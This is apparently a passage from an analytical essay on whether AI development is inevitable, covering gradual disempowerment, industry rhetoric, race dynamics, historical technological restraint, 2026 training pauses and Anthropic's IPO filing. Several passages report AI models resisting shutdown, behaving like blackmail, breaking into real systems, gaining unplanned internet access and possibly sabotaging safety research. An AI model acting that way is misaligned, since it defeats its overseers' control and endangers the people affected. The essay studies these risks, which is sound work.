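Andreessen isn't a consistent determinist either. He calls for the "conscious and deliberate propulsion" of technology to make Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns come true, but a real law of nature would not need anyone's help. He says that slowing AI down will cause deaths and calls this a form of murder, which makes sense only if people can slow it down. He also complains that the United States never built the 1,000 nuclear power plants that President Richard Nixon wanted by 2000, so by his own account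 politics held back a technology he considers superior. The manifesto makes more sense as a campaign document, in which Andreessen tells his supporters, as Marxist parties told theirs, both that history is on their side and that they have to fight.

### Losing control without a revolt

People could also lose control to machines that never disobey them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to run. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, and they also have influence because others need their work. In the United States, payments for labour are about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. Someone who wants a coffee can buy one because other people earn a living by supplying it and because the customer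 has earned the money to pay for it.

If AI could do nearly all the work people do more cheaply, people would lose both their wages and the influence that came with being needed. A firm that kept humans in charge of its decisions would be slower than its rivals and might go out of business. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Ideologies that ruined the communities holding them have tended to die out, but machines could keep spreading one however much it harmed people. Companies that grew rich from AI could also spend money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make these changes harder to reverse.

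In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but make fewer and fewer decisions. In the worse one, machines outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities, much as Moravec predicted for a completely free market. The process requires machines that can work without human direction, but they don't have to seek power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, lists gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than one. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* traces the idea to a 2019 essay in which Paul Christiano imagined humanity "going out with a whimper".

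Kulveit and colleagues present this as a risk rather than a certainty and suggest ways to reduce it, though they think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. Much of their argument rests on the claim that competitors will displace anyone who resists. This is convincing for a single firm but less so for a whole country, because a law requiring human decision-makers would bind every firm there equally. The argument therefore depends on AI companies gaining political influence before such laws pass, or on competition from countries that don't have such laws. Either could happen, but both depend on politics as well as technology.

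Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in such scenarios hardly react to what is happening to them. He examined this account and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses. He found that both describe feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it down, so he considers them essentially determinist.

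Jedlička thinks the scenarios leave out several things. People interpret changes and organise against them, as the Luddites did by smashing textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters did by striking in 2023, partly over AI. A single decision can fix the form of a technology for generations, as when Parliament settled Britain's dispute over railway gauges in 1846. China, the European Union and the United States regulate AI differently, so he doubts that people everywhere would lose influence in the same way. Psychologists have also found that people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to regain it, a response called reactance.

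Jedlička is right that the scenario gives opposition too little space. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and stop the process, but they answer mainly by describing more pressures in the same direction. Adding the missing mechanisms to the scenario would not always improve the outcome, though. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and the machines stayed in use. An early decision can lock in a bad system as easily as a good one. If Europe restrained AI and the United States did not, European firms would face the kind of competition Kulveit and colleagues describe.

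Jedlička expects workers and companies that depend on AI to defend it, and he accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment. He says his argument does not rule out an attempted takeover by AI. His critique is a good reason to doubt that people would lose control smoothly, but a much weaker reason to think they would keep it.

### What senators and executives say

Some legislators who could regulate AI believe it is inevitable. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach identified three beliefs that industry witnesses expressed and senators shared: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that it was inevitable, and that American companies developing it were advancing American values.

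William Dally, chief scientist of the chip-maker Nvidia, told a Senate subcommittee that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker said there was no way to put it back. The subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, said of experts' calls for a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with very few law enforcers.

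Blumenthal was one of the people who could have provided the law enforcers, so his account omitted his own role. But Leach goes too far in concluding that neither Blumenthal nor Altman would consider limiting the power of AI companies. Altman asked the subcommittee for an agency to license the most capable models, and later that year Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body. Altman and Blumenthal evidently thought that laws could influence AI even if they could not stop it. Dally's claim was also narrower than it sounds. Anyone can send software abroad at the press of a button, as he said, but Nvidia's chips have to go by ship or plane.

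Leach also noticed that industry witnesses described AI as inevitable but so fragile that strict rules would hold it back. Both claims could be true if strict American rules would only move the work to other countries, since AI would then be inevitable for the world but not for the United States. A senator could reasonably ask which kind of inevitability a witness meant.

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, analysed two texts by each of seven AI executives and investors, all published between 2017 and 2025. He labelled sentences that showed or challenged excessive trust in technology, gave some labels double weight, and calculated a score per 1,000 words. For example, a 2,000-word text might have six sentences that called technology the engine of progress, with a weight of two, and four that put efficiency first, with a weight of one. These would add 8 points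 per 1,000 words, and sceptical sentences would lower the score.

The executives differed widely. Andreessen's manifesto was strongly one-sided and acknowledged no concerns about AI, while Dario Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were rated strongly sceptical. Five of the seven writers scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. Ten of the 14 texts combined a nearly utopian future with the idea that technology drives progress. Pérez-Urbina's label for the second idea covers any sentence that treats technology as the "essential, primary, or inevitable" driver of progress, so a writer could receive it without calling anything inevitable.

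Pérez-Urbina also analysed part of a 2024 essay by Altman line by line. Altman wrote that after thousands of years of scientific progress "we have figured out how to melt sand", turn it into computer chips and "end up with systems capable of creating increasingly capable artificial intelligence". Pérez-Urbina argues that this makes AI look like the natural result of human history. He is right, because Altman's "we" includes everyone since the Stone Age and hides the few companies that chose to build these systems, and "end up with" makes a deliberate project sound like something that just happened.

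His claim that Altman portrays AI as having agency and people as passive is less convincing. He bases it on a sentence that begins "With these new abilities, we can have shared prosperity", in which "we" is the subject, and he added the word "AI" before "abilities". Altman's essay leaves out human decisions, but this passage doesn't suggest that the machines have a will.

None of these studies shows that talk of inevitability makes people expect machines to act for themselves. They record what people said or wrote, which may not be what they believed and may not have persuaded anyone. Leach suggests that senators took up ideas that the industry had introduced, but Senator Booker talked about the genie at the first hearing, about four months before Dally did at the third. Dally could have been repeating Booker, or both could have been using a cliché.

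Pérez-Urbina acknowledges that he cannot measure how executives' writing affects society and recommends surveys or experiments. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they cannot explain how these ideas reach policymakers and suggest interviews. In a simple experiment, researchers would give each person one of two versions of the same article, one saying "AI is coming" and the other "companies are building AI", then ask whether they expected AI to develop wishes of its own.

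### How a race can make the belief true

Believing that something is inevitable can also make it happen. Jedlička uses the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run, in which customers who think a bank is about to fail rush to withdraw their money and so cause it to fail, even if it was sound. Companies that believe someone is bound to build superintelligence can behave similarly.

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. Using invented numbers, each values the result at 3 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. If a company thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, it can expect 3*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1 from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is more than one half. Both companies do best when both hold back. But if each is convinced the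 other will race, both will race, and each will take the other's behaviour as proof that it was right.

The result changes if racing alone is worth 4 instead of 2. A company can then expect 3*p* + 1 from racing, which is always more than 3*p*, so it should race whatever it believes about its rival. Competition then causes the race, and changing companies' beliefs about each other would not stop it without an enforceable agreement. Vinge seems to have had this kind of race in mind. But racing alone is worth much less to a company that expects to lose control of the machine it builds. Fear of takeover could therefore make it possible to stop the race by changing what companies expect of each other.

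Altman's 2015 email to Musk, in which he hoped someone would beat Google to AI, shows how believing that AI is inevitable can intensify the race to build it. OpenAI began later that year, and when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried to launch a rival. Google might have built the same systems eventually, but OpenAI's founders helped create the competition they had expected.

Zachary notes in Technology and Society that a warning can have this effect too, as when Einstein's letter about a possible German bomb helped start a race to build one. He probably overstates the letter's influence. Roosevelt's first uranium committee began with only $6,000, and the full American effort came after a British report in 1941 concluded that a bomb was feasible. But British and American scientists feared that Germany would build one first, and that fear helped motivate them to build a weapon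 that Germany was not seriously trying to make.

People can also make a forecast come true without racing anyone. Kulveit and colleagues call one version of this "anticipatory disinvestment". If a law firm expects AI to do its junior lawyers' work within five years, it has little reason to train junior lawyers now, and students have less reason to study law. Five years later the firm will have too few experienced lawyers and will have to rely on AI, even if AI is worse than expected.

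A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the expected arrival of superintelligence become strong enough to redirect its development. Those reactions could even prevent superintelligence, although he thinks people might equally ignore the warnings. How people react probably depends largely on what else they have heard. Those who think machines are dangerous have a reason to organise, but they may see no point in it if they also think nobody can stop the machines.

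## Whether the development of AI can be steered

Determinists think nobody can stop dangerous machines, mainly because any country or company that holds back loses out to its competitors, and because inventors in different places have repeatedly come up with the same things once they had the means. They might be right, in which case organising against the machines would be pointless. Their opponents cite technologies that people delayed, reshaped or gave up. Both sides argued mostly from history until 2026, when companies and governments began to interrupt the development of AI itself.

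### Competition between societies

Dafoe thinks very different countries end up with much the same machines because military and economic competition eliminates the alternatives. He calls this military–economic adaptationism. Suppose one of ten rival states acquires a technology that makes its army much stronger. The other nine can adopt it too, find a powerful ally, or risk defeat. A few generations later, most of the surviving states use it, including some whose people never wanted it, even though nobody decided that every state should.

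This kind of determinism is more plausible than a law of technological development because people still make choices at every step. Dafoe treats it as one case of a wider process in which societies try out technologies and keep some of them. Taste or politics sometimes determines which ones they keep, as when cyclists settled on the low-wheeled bicycle, but taste matters less in war and trade.

How free a country is to refuse AI depends on the size of the advantage AI gives its rivals. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI raises economic growth from 2 to 3 per cent a year. After ten years, a country that refused AI would have an economy about 9 per cent smaller than a rival's that started at the same size. If AI raised growth to 20 per cent, the country's economy would be about a fifth the size of its rival's. A democracy might accept a 9 per cent loss for the sake of safety, but hardly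 any government could accept the larger one.

Dafoe's mechanism also depends on competition. If every country able to build a dangerous system agreed not to, and could check that the others were complying, no country would fall behind a rival by holding back. A government that expected to lose control of a machine would also have a selfish reason not to build it. But the benefits may come years before the loss of control, and a government that waits for proof of harm may act too late.

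### Mechanize's stream

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, make a bolder case than Dafoe's. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream flowing down into a valley. They write that people can put barriers in its way, but "these actions will only delay the inevitable". They expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses now.

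Like Heilbroner, Barnett and colleagues begin with inventions that several people made independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately found the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran their jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues add that the computing power needed to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and that OpenAI trained the model two years later.

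These cases are good evidence that a single inventor rarely matters. If Bell had chosen another trade, people would still have had telephones. But the cases are much weaker evidence about what whole societies can decide, because the rival inventors usually lived in similar societies that wanted the same thing, and nobody was trying to stop them. Bell and Gray both worked in the United States, and both came to the telephone while looking for a way to send several telegraph messages down one wire.

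Barnett and colleagues therefore compare societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs' civilisation had developed separately from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. Yet it had irrigated fields, cities laid out on street grids, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and compare this to evolution, which produced very similar eyes in octopuses and in animals with backbones.

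They also argue that people have managed to restrict nuclear power because a country can easily give it up and burn coal or gas instead. In their view, the true test of control is a technology that does something nothing else can, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built and kept despite international efforts to limit them. They give other examples of failed control. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption software in the 1990s and gave up within five years.

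Attempts to control machine designs and encryption software failed because the designs were easy to smuggle and the software was easy to copy. Controls on AI models that have already leaked or been publicly released could fail for the same reason, because a trained model is also a file that can be copied. But training a new leading model takes an enormous data centre, which is much harder to hide.

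Barnett and colleagues think AI will pass their test because it could raise productivity in almost every kind of work. They also think machines that replace workers will outcompete machines that assist them, because a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there, while a vacuum cleaner needs a person in the room. They concede that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but reply that it would take decades or centuries to give any country an advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation.

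### Drago's reply

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago names this outlook after John Calvin, who taught that God decides who will be saved before they are born. Drago thinks the outlook allows people to speed up a harmful technology without feeling responsible for the results. He also has a commercial interest, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that works on behalf of individual users.

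Drago disputes the claim that separate civilisations converge, pointing out that the peoples of Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. The Maya even built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians explain the absence of wheeled transport by the lack of animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only as pack animals.

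The llamas are irrelevant, since they lived thousands of miles away in the Andes, where the roads often climbed mountains by steps. But the wheeled toys are a problem for Barnett and colleagues, who list the wheel among the things that civilisations developed independently and use the Aztecs as their main example. Drago has shown that a society can know about a useful device for centuries and leave it unused. But this does not refute Dafoe, because the Aztecs had no neighbours with carts to compete against. The Spanish brought carts, and people in Mexico have used wheels ever since.

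*No True Scotland*, a later essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, argues that such premodern cases should carry some weight in thinking about the modern world, because they suggest that technology could have developed in more ways than people tend to assume. That seems right, but the cases should carry less weight for AI than for wheels, since news of an advance in AI reaches every competitor within hours.

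Drago's second example is renewable energy. For a long time solar and wind power could not compete with coal. Governments subsidised them anyway, manufacturers got better at making panels and turbines as they made more, and prices fell until solar and wind could compete. Drago overstates when he says that renewable sources produce close to half of all electricity. They made up nearly half of the world's generating capacity in 2024 but produced only about a third of its electricity. Still, governments chose a technology that the market would have neglected and made it cheap decades sooner.

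The example is good evidence that people can change the order in which technologies arrive, but weaker evidence that they can get rid of one, because the world burned more coal in 2024 than ever before. Drago wants developers to do for AI what subsidies did for solar power, by investing in tools that make workers more capable instead of replacing them. That could give employers a better alternative, but it would not stop anyone from building autonomous systems as well. He also took comfort from how poorly AI agents performed in 2025, but they have improved a lot since.

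Drago's most serious charge is that nothing could prove Mechanize's thesis wrong. If people fail to develop a technology, Mechanize's founders can say that it offered no decisive advantage. If people develop it late, the founders can say that the delay didn't matter. Barnett and colleagues do reason this way about nuclear power and cloning. The thesis can be made testable, though, if someone estimates a technology's advantage before finding out whether people adopted it. They would also have to say how long a delay counts as a refusal, because otherwise even a technology that people have avoided for 500 years could be described as late.

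Drago also thinks it is inconsistent for Mechanize to recruit engineers to bring about something it calls inevitable. This objection fails because Barnett and colleagues say people can choose whether full automation comes sooner or later, and they want it sooner. But in saying so they concede a lot to anyone worried about takeover, since a delay could give researchers time to learn how to control the machines. If ten more years of research halved the chance that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones, Carlsmith's overall estimate of the danger would also halve, even if the machines still arrived.

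### Technologies that people delayed or abandoned

Technological restraint is a decision to delay, limit or abandon a technology despite strong incentives to pursue it. When Joy called for relinquishment in 2000, his main example was biological weapons. Maas has since collected many more cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) and found that people at the time often thought the technology was inevitable.

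Some of his cases are delays that nobody intended. For centuries, people in England did not pursue mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. AI itself may have been delayed by decades. Early computers suited programs that follow written rules better than they suited neural networks, the method behind today's models, so researchers and funders concentrated on rule-based programs. Such accidents are evidence against the idea that technology develops on a fixed timetable, but they are not examples of steering.

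Other cases were deliberate. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up work on "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the planning stage. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms for some 250 years. This fits Dafoe's account well, because Japan faced no serious foreign threat for most of that time. After American warships arrived in 1853, it rearmed within a few decades.

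Maas also counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which they abandoned. Barnett and colleagues chose nuclear weapons as their test, but the result is more mixed than they suggest. Nobody prevented the first bomb, and the most powerful countries have kept theirs. But President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975, and there are nine today.

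Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that states built and forget those they cancelled. They also tend to assume in hindsight that a cancelled project could never have worked. The warning is fair, but his own list has the opposite bias because he looked for cases of restraint rather than a representative sample of tempting technologies. His survey therefore proves that restraint is possible but doesn't show how often it succeeds.

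He does not claim that restraint would be easy with AI. States have found it easier to give up projects that needed many years of work before they could earn money, that belonged to a single institution, or that the public disliked. In 2022 he thought these conditions were weak or missing for AI, which companies can sell at every stage of its development.

### Three temptations and what they were worth

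AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to measure how much people had given up. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the group looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching written work, then choose a promising one to study. Like Maas's survey, this method can't measure how often people resist such temptations. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated.

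| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Global organisations and large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, as accidents alarmed people and local protests became national movements |
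| Human challenge trials of vaccines | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | Ethics boards get more blame for harm than credit for benefits |

Geoengineering here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year. Until 2006 scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than fifty papers a year. Opponents still stopped both outdoor experiments that researchers tried to run between 2010 and 2023.

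The trillions in the table are what the whole world might gain. AI Impacts estimates that a large country acting alone would gain only about $10 billion a year. Both figures assume small side effects, an assumption the missing experiments would have tested. The restraint may be ending, since a British government agency agreed in 2025 to fund small outdoor trials.

Countries with similar technology have treated nuclear power differently. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors. Italy closed its plants after a referendum in 1987, and in 2011, 94 per cent of voters rejected a plan to build new ones. The United States never banned nuclear power, but its regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s.

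AI Impacts estimates how much the United States lost by not using more nuclear power. It assumes that reactors would have replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, or 800 million of the roughly 4 billion megawatt-hours Americans use each year. If nuclear power cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal, the saving would be $16 billion a year. But the $20 is a guess about what reactors would cost under better rules, and replacing natural gas instead would save almost nothing directly.

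Germany is a better example because it closed reactors that were already built and working. According to a study that AI Impacts cites, closing half of them added about $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. Germany gained about $0.2 billion a year from having less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents. The government knew that the decision would be expensive and went ahead after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Other countries have reversed similar decisions, including Belgium, which repealed its phase-out law in 2025.

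In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease, which gives an answer much faster than waiting for them to catch it. More than 38,000 people offered to take part in such trials for COVID-19, but researchers ran only one, after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts thinks challenge trials could have brought the vaccines forward by two months. One estimate put the pandemic's cost to the United States at $10–22 trillion over 25 months, and two months' share of that is $0.8–1.8 trillion. This assumes that factories could also have delivered the doses two months earlier.

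### Whether anyone was really tempted

A determinist can answer that most of these technologies were unprofitable or easy to replace. No single country would have collected the trillions from geoengineering. Germany could use coal instead, and drug companies could run ordinary trials. The same objection applies to Maas's list. For example, the United States put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit in 1963 to reflect radio signals, but communications satellites soon did the job better. Rick Korzekwa, who drew lessons from the three case studies in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, concedes much of this and calls the uncertainty over who would have gained "the biggest reason for doubt" about the cases.

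The objection is largely correct. It is hard to find a country that gave up a technology offering it a quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable advantage. South Africa comes close. It built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990 without a nuclear ally to protect it, but the threat they were built to counter was already receding.

However, people often deliberately weakened the temptation. South Korea and Taiwan gave up nuclear weapons programmes partly because the United States protected them and pressed them to stop. Coal has substitutes today because governments paid for solar panels when they were a bad investment. Restraint can also weaken the temptation. Korzekwa notes that reactors were getting cheaper until about 1970, when stricter rules and public opposition reduced the number of new plants and builders stopped learning how to make them cheaply. Restraint therefore helped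 to make nuclear power unprofitable, so its high cost can't fully explain the restraint. Even if determinists are right that people give up only the technologies they can do without, governments can change which technologies those are.

Governments would have more to change to steer AI than they did with geoengineering or nuclear power. Korzekwa expects companies to find AI easier to profit from than either. The taboo on geoengineering worked while the field was tiny, but AI already employs many people and has what Hughes calls momentum. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear power station under construction, but may struggle to tell whether a data centre is training an AI model or updating a search engine. Korzekwa also points out that two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as dangerous as one, while a single AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, limiting AI only as well as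 nuclear weapons have been limited would not be enough, since nine countries have nuclear weapons.

### Pauses, withdrawals and proposals in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for good results, as Axios reported in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules..." (August 2026). According to OpenAI's "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), a broader pause followed from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The company now trains such models without a live internet connection and can halt their output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

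Both pauses were delays, but the second also involved some steering, because OpenAI changed how it trains its models, though not what it was trying to build. It released GPT-6.2 Astra about six weeks after work resumed. The episode is good evidence that a leading company can stop without a law or an agreement with its rivals. It barely tests Dafoe's mechanism, because an eleven-day pause gives competitors little chance to overtake OpenAI.

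The US government went further on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", October 2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Senator Booker had said three years earlier that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, but officials had now kept two models withdrawn for nineteen days. This was possible because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. No government could recall a model this way once thousands of people had downloaded it.

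This only delayed the two models. But OpenAI also limited the initial release of another model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, and Lawfare describes the overall arrangement as licensing in practice. If it lasts, the government will steer which models reach the public and when. Controlling releases does less to prevent takeover than to prevent misuse, because a company can still train a dangerous model and use it internally.

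In September, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain traits thought to lead to it, and would pause the development of advanced AI. Congress has not passed it. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects in "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (November 2026) that the bill would reach well beyond future machines. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Even if an American ban passed, Vinge's objection that other countries could carry on would still apply. Still, Sanders had treated AI's arrival as settled less than a year earlier, so at least one politician no longer regards all AI development as inevitable.

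Altman has moved in a similar direction since his 2015 email to Musk. On 30 November 2026, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (November 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

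They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model chooses between when it predicts the next one. A model that always gave ten words equal probability would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower one. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but warned that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it. He also thought it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the kind of training by reward that led the boat-racing program to go round in circles.

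No company has yet accepted a limit, but the proposal is the most relevant of these events to the determinist argument because it would restrain rivals together. A limit that everyone could verify would remove much of each company's reason to race. It would have to cover every leading company, including those in China, and someone would have to check the figures.

### What would count against each side

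Determinism would be hard to defend if the leading companies reached an agreed limit and neither they nor anyone else passed it for many years, even though the companies could profit greatly by doing so. Determinists should say now how many years would be enough to count against their view. A country that largely declined AI for a decade and kept up with its rivals in wealth and security would also be evidence against it, because Dafoe's mechanism implies that such a country should fall behind.

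People who think AI can be steered would have to reconsider if a serious attempt failed. This would happen if the United States and China signed a treaty, inspected each other's large data centres, and punished companies that broke the rules, and someone still built the forbidden system within two or three years. It would also count against their view if companies adopted limits but raised them every time a new model came close, whether or not the safeguards were ready. The failure of a bill in Congress would be much weaker evidence that steering is impossible, since it would show only that legislators were unwilling to try.

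## What filings, markets and lobbying show about fear and money

If AI companies use fear as a sales device, their executives should warn about AI around the time they raise money, investors should respond well, and the warnings should fade once they start to drive away customers or political allies. If the executives are sincere, they should keep warning even when it hurts them, and their fear should change what their companies do.

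A sincere executive may also notice that warnings are good for business, so much of the evidence fits both real fear and a profit motive. The most useful cases are those where someone who cared only about money would have kept quiet. Anthropic provided several in 2026, the year it first sold shares to the public.

### Extinction in a prospectus

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales in the United States. The filing includes a prospectus, which describes the company's business and risks to potential buyers. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section ran to more than 90 pages and 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 words when Meta, the owner of Facebook, went public.

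Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people built and ran it without proper safeguards. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) quotes the full sentence.

Other passages describe things AI models had already done, including attempts to resist shutdown and behaviour "resembling blackmail". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights a less dramatic passage that matters more for human control. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it.

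Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and is not known for frightening people, used 50,400 words to describe its own risks, according to Mills, so the word count of Anthropic's section is less impressive than it looks. Much of that section covers ordinary business trouble, such as computing contracts that Anthropic must pay for even if its customers leave. Still, Anthropic gave risks a larger share of its filing than did its nearest comparison, SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that risks filled about 80 of the 261 main pages of Anthropic's draft, or 31 per cent. SpaceX gave them 38 pages of 277, or 14 per cent.

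American law explains much of Anthropic's candour. A company selling shares must describe the main risks, and buyers can sue if it leaves out something important. Courts have also allowed suits against companies that warned something might happen when it already had. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company for warning of possible privacy failures after it had already discovered one. Anthropic had published evidence of blackmail and break-ins by its own models, so omitting them would have been a serious legal risk.

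Readers can learn very little about a company's leaders from a warning that the law more or less requires. Suppose that 99 in 100 companies with frightened leaders would include the warning, as would 95 in 100 companies whose leaders were only pretending to be frightened. A reader who initially thought sincerity and pretence equally likely should put the chance of sincerity at 51 per cent after reading the warning.

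Disclosing risks helps protect a company from lawsuits by its shareholders, but it can help other people sue. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that Anthropic told investors its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Someone harmed by a model would find it easier to prove negligence if its makers had predicted the harm in writing. Anthropic's executives discussed catastrophe in speeches and essays for years before the offering, though no law required them to, so those statements are better evidence of what they believe than the filing is.

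### What the share price can show

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the expected range. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to ABC15's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion, beating SpaceX's June record of $75 billion. The banks handling the sale then used their option to buy more shares. Anthropic (2026) gave the final total as $93.5 billion, plus $26 billion of shares sold privately to seven companies.

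Anthropic's shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17 per cent above the offer price. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, adds that American share indexes hit seven-month lows at the time. But that rise is about normal for a first day. Jay Ritter, an economist who keeps records of American offerings, has found an average first-day rise of nearly 20 per cent since 1980, partly because banks tend to set the offer price low. Anyone who bought at the opening price of $111.50 had lost 13 per cent by the close.

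Investors may have bought despite the warning or without believing it. They may also have believed it and ignored it, because no other investment would protect them from extinction. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic safety researcher, has put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. If that happened, the shares would be worthless, but so would government bonds and supermarket shares. For an investor who accepts the estimate, the risk lowers the expected value of every investment by roughly the same proportion, so it gives no reason to prefer one to another.

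A disaster too small to kill Anthropic's shareholders could still ruin the company. Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. But shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, however much damage a company does. An investor could expect such a disaster and still think the shares worth buying, since other people would bear most of the losses.

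The seven private buyers included the chip-makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, along with Google and Microsoft, which rent out computing power. All of them had their own reasons to buy, since they can expect more business if Anthropic grows.

Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so its value rose by more than half in under six months. During that time the company called for a slowdown in AI, disclosed that its models had broken into real systems, and lost a researcher who accused it of recklessness. These events evidently did not scare investors away. The company's legal duty to weigh the public benefit against profit did not either, though *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) had suggested it might make some of them value the shares less. But the company's fast growth could explain the price even if fear played no part. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026)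 puts its revenue for the third quarter at $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the quarter before.

### The slowdown papers of June 2026

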